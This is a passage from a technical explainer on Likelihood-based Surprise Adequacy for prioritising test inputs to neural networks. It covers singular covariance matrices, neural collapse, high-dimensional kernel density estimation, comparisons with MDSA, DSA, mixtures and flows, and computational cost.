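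According to its documentation, SciPy's estimator does not support data confined to a lower-dimensional subspace; the documentation suggests principal component analysis. The tester keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, projects each trace onto them and fits the density to these shorter traces. This removes silent and duplicate neurons in one step, because both produce zero eigenvalues.

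Projection can also remove the direction in which an input is new. In the example with two duplicate neurons, the analysis keeps their common movement and drops the difference between them. The input with activations of 1.6 and 1.4 then scores 0.39, the same as the input with both at 1.5. Projection thus ignores a difference that would get enormous weight if a tiny constant were added instead. To avoid both extremes, a tester can combine the projected LSA with a second score, the distance between the original trace and its projection. That distance is zero for the input with equal activations and 0.14 for the other.

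Some fits still fail after all this, and the program by Weiss and Tonella then returns a score of 0. Kim and colleagues set their limits for surprise coverage by hand, so these are not measured ranges, but they give an idea of where a 0 would fall:

| Network | Lower limit | Upper limit | Where a 0 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −200 | 400 | a third of the way up |
| SVHN | 0 | 2,500 | at the bottom |
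| Chauffeur | −70 | 0 | at the top |

For a classifier, the program fits one density per class, so if the fit for one class fails, every input the network assigns to that class gets a 0. On a network like the one for SVHN, all the misclassified inputs among them would go to the end of the queue for labelling. An error message or a missing value would be safer than a 0.

The software page for dnn-tip says the density estimator is not numerically stable and suggests MDSA as a faster, stable alternative with similar results. MDSA avoids the determinant, so it can't fail when the determinant is too small to store. But it still needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the poor CIFAR-100 ranking suggests that a stable program can produce unreliable scores when there are too few traces.

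Before choosing a repair, a tester can list the eigenvalues of each class's covariance matrix. If the zeros match silent neurons, they suggest using a threshold or a separate flag. Exactly d − n + 1 zeros suggest that the class has too few traces, which more training inputs would fix. If no eigenvalue is close to zero compared with the largest, the matrix can be inverted and the problem is probably the determinant.

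### Neural collapse

Training alone can also remove nearly all the variation in a class's traces. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern called neural collapse, which appears in many classifiers late in training. It typically begins once the network makes almost no errors on its training data but training continues to lower the loss, the quantity it minimizes. The activations that feed the output layer then concentrate around their class mean until variation within a class becomes negligible. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. In the end, the network in effect chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the input's activations.

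LSA measures surprise against the variation within a class, so collapse should matter when LSA is fitted to the last hidden layer. The reasoning below is from the formulas, since Liu and colleagues use collapse for a different purpose. They use the angles between the output layer's weights to select versions of the network saved during training, then prioritize inputs whose predictions change between those versions.

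If all variation within a class shrank by the same factor for training and new inputs, LSA would change only by a constant, so the ranking within the class would stay the same. But the variation among new inputs may shrink less, because the network was not trained on them. If ordinary new images varied three times as widely as training images in each of 128 directions, their scores would rise by several hundred points, and a tester who compared them with training scores would find nearly every new image surprising.

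The variance threshold would not handle collapse well either. The class means stay far apart, so the neurons still vary over the whole training set, and a threshold on overall variance would remove almost none of them. A threshold within each class could remove nearly all of them. If the MNIST network's standard deviations within classes fell to a tenth of their current size, the variances would fall to a hundredth. The default threshold of 0.00001, applied within classes, would then remove the neurons whose variance is now below 0.001, leaving only 70 of the 128.

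Extreme collapse would also make the variation within a class too small for stored activations to record accurately. Programs commonly store activations in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 10, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.000001 apart. If the real variation within a class were smaller than that, the covariance matrix would mostly describe rounding errors.

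Even before that point, LSA might add little to simpler scores. If the training traces of a class are much closer to one another than to a new input, all the kernels are centred at nearly the same point, and LSA ranks inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, as MDSA does.

Kim and colleagues' experiments do not show how much collapse contributes in practice. On MNIST, LSA detected most attacks less well in the last hidden layer than in earlier ones. Collapse could explain this, but so could differences in layer width or in the features each layer represents. Many neurons in the last hidden layer also have low variance, but small activations would produce low variance without any collapse.

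A tester can check for the problem by comparing how much the traces within each predicted class vary for training inputs and for ordinary held-out inputs, which the network never trained on. If the held-out traces vary much more, the tester can fit the density to some of them and score the rest, as long as each class has more held-out traces than there are neurons. This needs no labels. The tester can also use an earlier layer, where the traces within a class may still vary enough for a useful fit.

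## What happens in spaces of a hundred or more dimensions

A class with 5,000 training traces and 128 neurons that all vary independently has an invertible covariance matrix, so the fit runs without an error and ordinary inputs get finite scores. The estimated density can still be wrong by an enormous factor, because 5,000 traces are far too few to estimate a density accurately in 128 dimensions. Within a class, LSA then depends mostly on how far a trace is from the class mean and how close it is to a few training traces.

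### How much data an accurate density takes

If the true density is smooth and the bandwidth suits the sample, the mean squared error of a KDE in d dimensions falls in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the sample size. Halving the error therefore requires 2^((d+4)/4) times as much data.

| Neurons (d) | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | 2.8 times |
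| 10 | 11 times |
| 64 | 131,072 times |
| 128 | 8.6 billion times (2³³) |

With 128 neurons, a class of 5,000 traces would have to grow to about 43 trillion.

The rate describes how fast the error falls, but not how large it is at the start. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of course notes, compares the sample sizes needed for equal accuracy. If we ignore constants that differ between dimensions, matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes 100^((d+4)/5) points in d dimensions. That is about 630 points for three dimensions, 63,000 for eight and 6 × 10⁵² for 128.

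For normal data we can include the constants. Suppose the true density is a standard normal and we estimate it at its peak with a round Gaussian kernel of width h. The squared error, as a fraction of the squared true density, is:

( (1+h²)^(−d/2) − 1 )² + (1/n) · ( h^(−d) · (h²+2)^(−d/2) − (1+h²)^(−d) )

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. In 1986, Silverman used this case for a well-known table of the sample sizes needed to keep the error below 0.1 at the best width. This requires 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten. For 128 dimensions, the same formula gives about 10¹²⁶.

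A better estimator can't remove the problem in general, because no estimator can improve on the rate without assuming extra smoothness (*A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, 2017). For densities with more than r derivatives, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a rate of n^(−2r/(2r+d)), so with r = 10 and 128 neurons, halving the error would take only about 170 times the data. But the Gaussian kernel can't reach this rate, and the kernels that can must be negative in places. The estimated density could then be negative too, which would leave LSA undefined because it takes the density's logarithm.

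Measuring the error differently doesn't help either. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that the best kernel widths for absolute and squared error are nearly equal in every dimension.

### Nearly equal distances

The shortage of data also shows in the distances between traces. Suppose a class's traces follow a normal distribution and we rescale them so that their covariance is the identity matrix. Each neuron then adds a random amount, 2 on average, to the squared distance between two traces. Over 128 neurons these amounts largely even out, so the squared distance is usually near 256 and the distance near 16. For a typical new trace, the nearest of 5,000 training traces is about 13 away and the farthest about 19. With one neuron, the nearest training value to an input one standard deviation from the mean would typically be about 0.0004 away, and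 the farthest more than 4 away.

Distance concentration is the effect in which the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest as the number of dimensions grows (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*).

Training traces still contribute very unequally to the density, because the kernel decays exponentially with the squared distance, and the squared distances differ by large amounts. At the Scott factor of 0.94, a training trace at distance 13 contributes about 3 × 10²¹ times as much as one at distance 16.

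Biroli and Mézard derive how concentrated the contributions are by squaring each training trace's share of the estimated density and adding up the squares. The sum is 1 if one trace supplies everything and 1/5,000 if all 5,000 contribute equally. For normal data with 128 neurons and the Scott factor, their formulas give about 0.65, as if one and a half traces supplied the whole density. The formulas are exact only for infinitely large n and d, but in a simulation with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, they found very good agreement with their predicted estimation error. *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (2024) derives the same kind of transition for kernels that average known outputs instead of estimating a density.

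Large distances also make tiny kernel values more likely to round to zero (underflow), which can produce infinite scores. With one neuron and 5,000 traces, underflow occurs in double precision when the nearest training value is about 7 standard deviations away. With 128 neurons, it occurs at a rescaled distance of about 36, less than three times the ordinary distance of 13. In single precision the limit is about 13.5, so some ordinary inputs would also get infinite scores. The logarithmic form of the calculation avoids this problem.

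### What LSA measures in 128 dimensions

Let a be the new trace and bᵢ a training trace, both rescaled and measured from the class mean. The length of a, written r, is the input's MDSA. The squared distance between the two traces is:

|a − bᵢ|² = r² + |bᵢ|² − 2 a·bᵢ

The middle term averages 128 and varies little from one training trace to the next, so inputs differ mainly in r² and in the last term, which is large when a training trace points in nearly the same direction as the new one. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so even the best-aligned of 5,000 unrelated training traces lowers the squared distance by only about 7r.

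For inputs far from the mean, LSA therefore depends mostly on r². If r doubles from its ordinary value of 11.3 to 22.6, r² rises by about 384, and the alignment term offsets only about 80 of that. LSA then ranks the inputs of a class almost as MDSA does. Among ordinary inputs, r varies less, so it matters more whether a training trace lies nearby. For normally distributed data with 128 neurons and 5,000 traces, a rough calculation gives a correlation of 0.85 to 0.9 between LSA and MDSA among ordinary inputs of one class.

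Kim and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agree on real networks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Network | LSA and MDSA | LSA and DSA | DSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| SVHN | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Dave-2 | 0.73 | – | – |
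| Chauffeur | 0.88 | – | – |

LSA mostly reproduces the MDSA ranking on CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Chauffeur, as the calculation suggests, but the two rankings agree much less on MNIST and Dave-2. The offset between classes may explain the difference on MNIST, because it affects LSA but not MDSA. A tester could check this by computing the correlation within each predicted class. The offset can't explain the difference on Dave-2, which has no classes. The traces there may form several clusters, so an input can be far from the overall mean but close to many training traces.

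The 2023 article prints the formula for MDSA without the matrix inverse, as √((x−μ)ᵀC(x−μ)), where μ is the mean trace and C the covariance matrix. Code that follows this formula gives very different scores. If one neuron has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 0.01, a deviation of one standard deviation should add 1 to the squared distance in either case. Without the inverse, it adds 10,000 for the first neuron and 0.0001 for the second. The omission is probably a misprint, since the article's discussion of MDSA's running time includes the time needed to invert the matrix.

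DSA is the outlier on CIFAR-10, where its ranking is nearly unrelated to LSA's. Kim and colleagues note that the scores also detect different attacks in that layer. LSA and MDSA reached a ROC-AUC above 99% against BIM-B, while DSA reached about 66%. Against Carlini-Wagner, LSA and MDSA were close to chance and DSA reached about 80%.

Scaling may explain part of this, because DSA uses plain distances, to which neurons with small activations contribute little, while LSA and MDSA give every direction equal weight. It can't be the whole explanation, because LSA and DSA have a correlation of 0.75 on the MNIST layer, which has a similar mix of high-variance and low-variance neurons. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation of the three. Where the LSA and MDSA rankings agree as closely as on SVHN, a tester loses little by following that advice, and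 would learn more from adding DSA than from adding LSA.

### A wrong density can still give the right order

Testers usually need only to rank inputs by surprise, and the ranking can be right even when the density estimates are badly wrong. The table compares the true negative log-density of 128-dimensional normal data with the approximate LSA score computed from 5,000 training traces using Scott's rule.

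| Position of the new trace | True value | LSA |
|---|---|---|
| At the class mean | 118 | 161 |
| At the ordinary distance from the mean (11.3) | 182 | 213 |
| At twice that distance | 374 | 391 |

For an ordinary trace, LSA is about 30 points too high, so the estimated density is roughly ten trillion times too low. The error shrinks with distance, so the gaps in LSA between the three positions are too small, but their order is still correct.

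Tests with smaller training samples suggest that the order is also stable on real networks. When Kim and colleagues fitted LSA to a random tenth of the training data, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.94 on MNIST, 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. A random tenth leaves out most inputs' nearest training traces, so whether an input happens to have a trace nearby must have little effect on these rankings. The densities could still be inaccurate, because a score that depended only on the class mean and covariance would be at least as stable. MDSA, which is such a score, had correlations of 0.98 or higher in the same test on these three networks.

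The argument works best within one class. Across classes, the error in the density depends on how many traces each class has. If two classes had the same true density but one had 500 training traces and the other 5,000, ordinary inputs of the smaller class would score about 4 points higher. Ordinary scores within a class vary by about 8 points in this example, so the bias can reorder many inputs but not hide a very unusual one. The argument also fails if the score is used as a probability, for example to estimate how often similar inputs would occur.

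### Why the most probable trace is not a typical one

A trace exactly at the class mean has the lowest score in the table, even though ordinary inputs almost never produce one. The density is highest at the mean, but very little volume lies near it. In 128 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2¹²⁸. The chance of finding a trace in a small region is the density there times the region's volume, and the growth in volume outweighs the fall in density until the distance from the mean reaches about 11.3.

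Nearly all traces therefore lie in a thin shell at about that distance. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) calls this thin-shell concentration. For normally distributed data, the chance that a trace lies less than half that distance from the mean is below one in 10¹⁸.

This matters if some unusual inputs produce activations closer to the class mean than ordinary inputs do. For example, a heavily blurred photograph might give every neuron roughly its mean value for the predicted class. Both LSA and MDSA would then rank it as more familiar than any ordinary photograph, even though no training photograph produced such activations.

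A tester can look for such inputs by treating unusually low scores as suspicious too. In the example, ordinary inputs score about 213, give or take 8, so a score of 161 stands out as clearly as a very high one. On a real network, the tester can estimate the ordinary range from held-out inputs of the same predicted class. Some low-scoring inputs will be easy, so it makes sense to label a few of them before giving them priority.

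### When activations lie near a curved surface

Everything so far assumes that traces vary freely in all 128 directions, but real activations may not. Traces might lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface is called the intrinsic dimension.

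Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activation traces in several image networks trained on ImageNet. Their method, TwoNN, divides each trace's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest, then finds the dimension that best fits these ratios. Half of the ratios exceed 2 on a line, 1.04 in 18 dimensions, and only 1.005 in 128 dimensions.

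The estimates peaked at 100 to 120 in the earlier layers of the larger networks and fell to about 12 to 25 in the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 neurons. The surfaces were also strongly curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the estimate was about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to account for 90% of the variance.

A low intrinsic dimension makes density estimation much easier. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) describes how the squared error on a surface of dimension k can fall as n^(−4/(k+4)), however many dimensions surround it. With k = 18, halving the error takes 45 times as much data, rather than billions of times as much. To reach this rate, the bandwidth must shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(k+4)), but Scott's rule in LSA uses the number of neurons in place of k. With 128 neurons, the kernels hardly narrow as the training set grows, so the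 bias falls as slowly as it would if the data filled all 128 dimensions.

The tester could put k in the exponent, which would lower the factor for 5,000 traces from 0.94 to 0.68. LSA would then become even more like a nearest-neighbour score.

LSA could benefit from a surface even without this change. An input that leaves the surface moves away from all the training traces, so its score can rise even if the density along the surface is badly estimated. Feinman and colleagues expected adversarial examples to move this way. LSA and MDSA can also differ when the training traces densely cover a curved surface. If the traces lie around a hollow centre, like points on a sphere, a trace at the centre has an MDSA of zero although no training trace is near it. Its LSA can still be high if ordinary traces have much closer neighbours.

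Two studies from 2026 give reasons to distrust the measured dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer prove that in most network designs the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and stretching of this kind can't turn a surface into one of higher dimension. The standard estimates do rise in the early layers, so they can't match the true dimension, even after correcting for a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

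Huang and colleagues generated artificial data with 70 dimensions in which some points had much larger coordinates overall than others. A standard method that combines distances and angles gave an estimate of 22.8 dimensions. After they adjusted how the method treats angles, it gave 66.7.

For LSA, the true dimension matters less than whether each new trace has some training traces much closer to it than the rest. A tester can measure this directly on ordinary held-out inputs by dividing the rescaled distance to the nearest training trace by the average distance to all of them. With 5,000 traces, the ratio should be about 0.8 if they vary freely in 128 dimensions and about 0.5 if they behave like 18-dimensional data. A ratio near 0.8 suggests that the individual training traces add little information beyond their mean and covariance, and that MDSA would work as well as LSA.

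### Describing each class with a few clusters

If the data can't support a KDE, the tester can fit a model with fewer free quantities, such as a Gaussian mixture of a few bell-shaped clusters. In 2021, Kim and Yoo, in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, used it to build a variant of LSA called MLSA. (The first author is Seah Kim, not the Jinhan Kim who introduced LSA.) The density is:

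f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · N( a(x) | μⱼ, Cⱼ )

Here N is the normal density, and each cluster j has weight wⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance matrix Cⱼ. The score is again −ln f(x).

With a single cluster, MLSA equals half the squared MDSA plus a constant, so the two give the same ranking. With one cluster per training trace and the same covariance matrix for all of them, the mixture is a KDE. The tester can choose how much local detail to fit by changing the number of clusters. If the true density is such a mixture, the squared error eventually halves each time the amount of data doubles, in any number of dimensions. If it isn't, some error remains however much data the tester adds. Each cluster needs its own invertible covariance matrix, which takes at least 129 traces for 128 neurons.

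Kim and Yoo turned to mixtures because mixtures seemed necessary for language models. In their two-dimensional maps, the traces from an image classifier formed one cluster per class, but those from a network that labels names in text formed several clusters within a single label. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so results on actual tasks are better evidence.

They tested three tasks, sorting the inputs by each score and plotting the network's accuracy as they added more inputs:

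- **Text classification:** Ordinary LSA and MDSA worked well on film reviews and news articles. They did worse on a five-level sentiment task, where the network itself was right only 44.6% of the time.
- **Labelling names:** LSA failed to separate easy from hard words for some labels and ranked them backwards for others. MLSA fixed several of these cases.
- **Answering questions:** For one network, questions with high LSA scores had more correct answers than questions with low ones. MLSA reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

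The case for mixtures is therefore strongest in name labelling, where the traces also appeared to form several groups per label. Kim and Yoo judged the results from plots and gave no overall figure for the improvement, so it is hard to say how much a tester would gain. A mixture also can't recover information missing from the traces. The question-answering networks produce answers of varying length, and Kim and Yoo kept only activations for the first and last words of each answer, which may have discarded what made a question hard. Weiss and Tonella also included mixture scores in their 2022 comparison on other tasks.

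### Normalizing flows

Recent work on out-of-distribution detection often uses a more flexible density model, the normalizing flow. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes it as an invertible map g that transforms the data into a standard normal distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the score:

−ln p(a) = ½ |g(a)|² + (d/2) · ln 2π − ln |det J(a)|

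J is the Jacobian matrix of g. The map g is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make the training traces as probable as possible. If g could only rescale and shift the traces, the score would rank inputs as MDSA does. Because g can also bend the space, a flow can fit curved clusters that a single normal distribution can't.

Several studies fit flows to the activations of a trained network, much as LSA fits a KDE. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) combines features from an image network into one vector, scales it to length 1 and passes it through a four-stage flow. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats high negative log-likelihood as a sign of an unusual input, and computes it across the feature map to find which regions are uncertain.

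*SAFe* (2026), a method for finding unfamiliar objects in images, is even closer to LSA. It trains a separate flow for each layer it uses, with the class as an extra input, so a single flow can represent a different density for every class. It also treats each position in a feature map as a separate sample, which keeps the location information that averaging the map would remove and provides many more training samples per image. But neighbouring positions are similar, so these samples contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

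Outside software testing, *Learning What's Real* (2026) ranks unusual galaxies by a flow's negative log-likelihood. It trains the flow on 80% of about 100,000 galaxies and then scores all of them. A tester who copied this design would do better to compare only inputs held out of training, since a flexible model can assign too high a density to its own training data.

The limit on density estimation also applies to flows. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* explains, every estimator has some density for which it converges as slowly as a KDE does. A flow can do better only if real activations have a structure that its map can learn from the available traces. The networks inside the medical-imaging flow have layers of 512, 1,024 and 512 units, so each contains about a million weights. One MNIST class provides only about 5,000 traces to train them on, which is a reason to share one flow between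 classes, as *SAFe* does.

Flows can also fail on data that lie near a surface. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a three-dimensional example in which the points of interest lie near a circle in a plane. The flow stretches and compresses space perpendicular to the plane, which distorts the density within the plane. It therefore often overestimates the likelihood of points away from the circle.

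These studies test how well flows detect unfamiliar inputs rather than ordinary mistakes, so they don't show whether a flow would rank a tester's inputs better than LSA. In the earlier comparison by Ding and colleagues, changing the network that supplied the features affected the results far more than changing the scoring method, which also suggests that the gains would be limited. A tester can start with MDSA, which needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, and try a mixture if the traces of a class form separate groups. A flow is worth using only if it finds more errors than these methods on a small labelled sample.

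## What the score costs to compute

LSA compares an input with every training trace of its predicted class, while MDSA compares it only with the class mean. LSA's comparisons take up most of its run time on a small network, but on a large one most of the time is spent running the training data through the network, which both scores require.

### The cost of each step

Preparation starts with a forward pass through the network for every training input. For a classifier, the pass must reach the output because the software needs the predicted class, but for a steering network it can stop at the recorded layer. The software then stores the traces, computes their covariance matrix and factorizes it. Scott's rule adds almost no computation because it is a short formula in n and d.

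The software can then use the Cholesky factor to rescale all the stored traces once. After that, each Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance, which takes about d multiplications instead of d².

The table gives approximate computing requirements for two cases. The first is an image classifier with 50,000 training traces of 128 neurons, split into ten classes with one density fitted to each. The second is a language model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a single density fitted to a million stored traces, one per text. The classifier's figures are totals for all ten densities, except in the last row.

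| Step | Cost of one fit | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the traces | n·d numbers | 26 MB | 16 GB |
| Covariance matrix | n·d² multiplications | 8 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Factorization | d³/3 | 7 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Rescaling the stored traces | n·d²/2 | 4 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Comparing one new input | n·d | 6 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁹ |

The factorization takes the least computation of any part of the preparation in both cases. Kim and colleagues argue that inverting the matrix usually dominates MDSA's preparation, because complex networks typically have far more neurons in a trace than there are training inputs. That was not the case in their own experiments, which used 64 to 128 neurons and tens of thousands of training inputs. LSA also requires fewer neurons than training inputs, because the covariance matrix has no inverse when d is as large as n.

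For the language model, the forward passes take far more computation than anything in the table. A model with hidden states of this size often has about 7 billion weights, and processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly one multiplication per weight. A million texts of 200 tokens would need 1.4 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, about 80,000 times as many as the covariance matrix. Comparing a new text with all million traces adds only 0.3% to the computation for its own forward pass. Memory is more likely to be an obstacle, since the traces take up 16 GB in single precision and 33 GB in double.

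Memory can also run out during scoring if a program subtracts every training trace from each new trace in a batch and keeps all the differences. Weiss and Tonella calculate the memory needed for DSA with 60,000 training traces of 1,600 activations. With eight threads each handling 32 inputs, the differences could fill more than 98 GB. A program can avoid storing them by computing each squared distance from the traces' lengths and dot product, as in the earlier formula. It then needs one number per pair of traces, or about 61 MB for the same 256 inputs.

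The score takes more multiplications to compute with an older version of SciPy, which does not rescale the traces. That version computes a log-density by multiplying every difference between traces by the inverse covariance matrix, which takes d² multiplications per training trace. For the image classifier, that is 82 million multiplications per new input instead of 640,000. In September 2022, mdhaber (2022) replaced the inverse with the Cholesky factor in *ENH*, a change to SciPy's code.

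The current version of Kern's program still stores the original traces and passes them to the scoring routine, which rescales them at every call. For one class of the image classifier, this rescaling takes about 64 times as much arithmetic as comparing a single input. It is therefore better to pass all the inputs of a class in one call than to loop over them.

### Where the quadratic and cubic figures come from

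For a fixed number of neurons, the time to fit the KDE in LSA grows in proportion to n, the number of training traces. Weiss and Tonella write that a Gaussian KDE is slow to train, with run times quadratic or even cubic in n, but this is not true of LSA's KDE.

The cited paper, *Kernel density estimation, kernel methods, and fast learning in large data sets* (2014), gives cubic time and quadratic memory in its abstract, but for the simplest way of training support vector machines rather than for kernel density estimation (KDE). Support vector machines are classifiers that also use kernels, but training one means solving an optimization problem that involves every pair of training points, while fitting a KDE involves no optimization.

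Bakshi, Indyk and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sub-quadratic Algorithms for Kernel Matrices via Kernel Density Estimation* that most kernel algorithms first compute the full n-by-n table of kernel values between training points, which takes time quadratic in n. LSA would need that table only if a tester scored the training set against itself.

Choosing the bandwidth from the data can also take quadratic time. Raykar, Duraiswami and Zhao (2010), in *Fast Computation of Kernel Estimators*, report that the most successful methods take about n² operations. Scott's rule avoids this, but leave-one-out likelihood compares every training trace with every other. For the image classifier, trying one bandwidth that way would take about five times as much arithmetic as scoring 10,000 test images.

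Raykar and colleagues describe kernel density scoring as quadratic, since scoring m new inputs against n training traces takes n·m kernel evaluations. This fits LSA in the sense that doubling both sets quadruples the work, although doubling only the training set doubles it.

### Measured run times

Kim and colleagues timed LSA and MDSA on a machine with an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, an Intel i7-8700 processor and 32 GB of memory. The comparison counts in the table are estimates that assume all classes are the same size.

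| Dataset | Comparisons | LSA | MDSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 million | 84 s | 8 s | 77 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 89 s | 26 s | 63 s |
| SVHN | 191 million | 325 s | 16 s | 309 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 million | 27 s | 20 s | 7 s |
| ImageNet | 64 million | 16,276 s | 15,304 s | 972 s |

MDSA needs the same traces and the same covariance matrix, so the last column is mostly the time spent comparing new inputs with individual training traces. On the first four datasets, this is 1.3 to 1.6 microseconds per comparison, which fits the n·m rule well. CIFAR-100 takes little time because its training data are split into 100 classes, so each test image is compared with only about 500 traces.

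LSA took about four and a half hours on ImageNet with the InceptionV3 network. Kim and colleagues found that forward passes over the training images accounted for 67% and 72% of the execution time. If these figures are for LSA and MDSA in that order, the forward passes took about 11,000 seconds for each method, at almost 120 images a second. They do not break down the rest of the time, but most of LSA's can't come from the kernel sum, because MDSA, which has no kernel sum, also spent about 4,300 seconds on work other than forward passes.

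The reported timings for the two steering networks apparently start from stored traces, because MDSA took 0.08 seconds on Dave-2, far too little time to run 101,396 training images through a network. LSA took 68 seconds on Dave-2 because, without classes, it had to compare each new image with all the training images.

Weiss and colleagues timed only the scoring of the 10,000 MNIST test images, not the preparation. Their rewrite of the inventors' program cut the time from 10 to 4 seconds on a 2019 MacBook Pro but left it at 12 seconds on a desktop with an AMD Threadripper processor. They suspect the operating system explains the difference. They timed each program only once, so the saving on the laptop may not be typical.

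The rewrite helped DSA far more than LSA. On the desktop, DSA's running time fell from 132 seconds to 4 when it used several processor threads, which made it faster than LSA. Which score is faster therefore depends on the implementation.

In Weiss and Tonella's later experiments, LSA took 152 seconds on an MNIST test set and MDSA took 60, while scores computed only from the network's output took about a second. Published times for LSA on these digits range from 4 to 152 seconds. The studies used different machines and networks, and Weiss and Tonella's traces had 1,600 activations, compared with 128 in the layer that Kim and colleagues used. A tester can estimate the time on a new network from the formulas and a small trial run.

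### Fitting the density to a sample

The simplest way to save time is to fit the density to a random part of the training data. In the sampling experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each sample size and also measured the time it saved. The LSA results for a 10% sample were:

| Network | Full training set | 10% sample | Speed-up | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
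| MNIST | 84.4 s | 12.1 s | 7.0 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 324.8 s | 49.8 s | 6.5 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 s | 16.9 s | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.9 s | 13.9 s | 1.9 | none (the fit failed) |
| Dave-2 | 68.0 s | 8.6 s | 7.9 | 0.92 |
| Chauffeur | 91.8 s | 34.5 s | 2.7 | 0.97 |

Where the fit worked, the ranking stayed close to the original and LSA ran 2.7 to 7.9 times as fast. Kim and colleagues state in the caption for these results that the correlation was above 0.80 in all cases, but the failed LSA fit and MDSA's poor ranking on CIFAR-100 contradict this.

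The speed-up stays below ten because some of the work does not depend on the number of training traces. For Chauffeur, this fixed work appears to take about 28 seconds, judging by the times. On ImageNet, nearly all the work is for training images, so the time falls almost in proportion to the sample size. A 30% sample took 5,024 seconds instead of 16,276, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A 50% sample took 8,237 seconds, with a correlation of 0.98.

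Two sets of scores with a high rank correlation can still differ in their highest-scoring inputs, which are the ones a tester labels. If the two sets jointly followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, about a quarter of the top 5% in one set would be missing from the top 5% in the other. For MNIST, that would be about 125 of the 500 most surprising images. The images that replace them may include just as many errors, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

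Weiss and colleagues tested LSA with samples of the training data across 100 retrained MNIST networks. With half of the data, LSA distinguished altered digits from ordinary ones well. Sampling affected it slightly more than it affected DSA, which did well with a third. With a 10% sample, scoring the test set on the laptop took 0.84 seconds instead of 4.24.

They also tried two selective ways of sampling for DSA, one that keeps the least surprising traces and one that drops near-duplicates. They ruled out both for LSA. Dropping near-duplicates removes traces from the regions where training traces are dense, which distorts the density LSA is supposed to measure.

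LSA fits each class separately, so a tester could still avoid this problem by using the training labels, which are already available, to draw the same number of training inputs from every class. The network's predictions will differ from some of those labels, so each class needs extra inputs beyond the d + 1 traces required for an invertible covariance matrix.

Sampling before the forward passes reduces all the computation and storage that depend on n. Sampling afterwards reduces only storage and comparisons, but it lets the tester compute the covariance matrix from all the traces, so a small sample does not make the matrix singular. Weiss and Tonella point out for MDSA that a program can build up the covariance matrix from a stream of traces without storing them. For LSA, a program could do the same and keep only a random tenth of the traces as kernel centres. For the language model, that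 would cut storage from 16 GB to 1.6 GB and make scoring ten times as fast. SciPy's estimator computes the covariance from the traces it stores, so the tester would have to modify it.

### Faster kernel sums

Statisticians and computer scientists have developed many ways to approximate a sum of kernels without evaluating every one. These methods speed up only the comparison of new inputs with training traces. Computing the kernel sum instantly could save at most about 77 of LSA's 84 seconds on MNIST, and about 1,000 of its 16,276 seconds, or 6%, on ImageNet.

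LSA also needs the density to be accurate in relative terms, because the score depends on its logarithm. A relative error of 10% changes the score by only about 0.1, but even a small absolute error can change it greatly when the density is close to zero. In the earlier one-neuron example, an activation of 9.0 had a density of 0.0000000024 and a score of 19.8. An approximation with an absolute error of up to 0.000001 could give that input any score above about 13.8, including infinity.

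The most common shortcut is binning, which replaces the training points with counts on a regular grid. Raykar and colleagues instead group nearby points into intervals and expand the kernel around each interval's centre as a short series. The program computes the coefficients once, so the total computation grows with n + m instead of n·m. In their tests, their method was almost twice as fast as the best binning methods and about five orders of magnitude more accurate.

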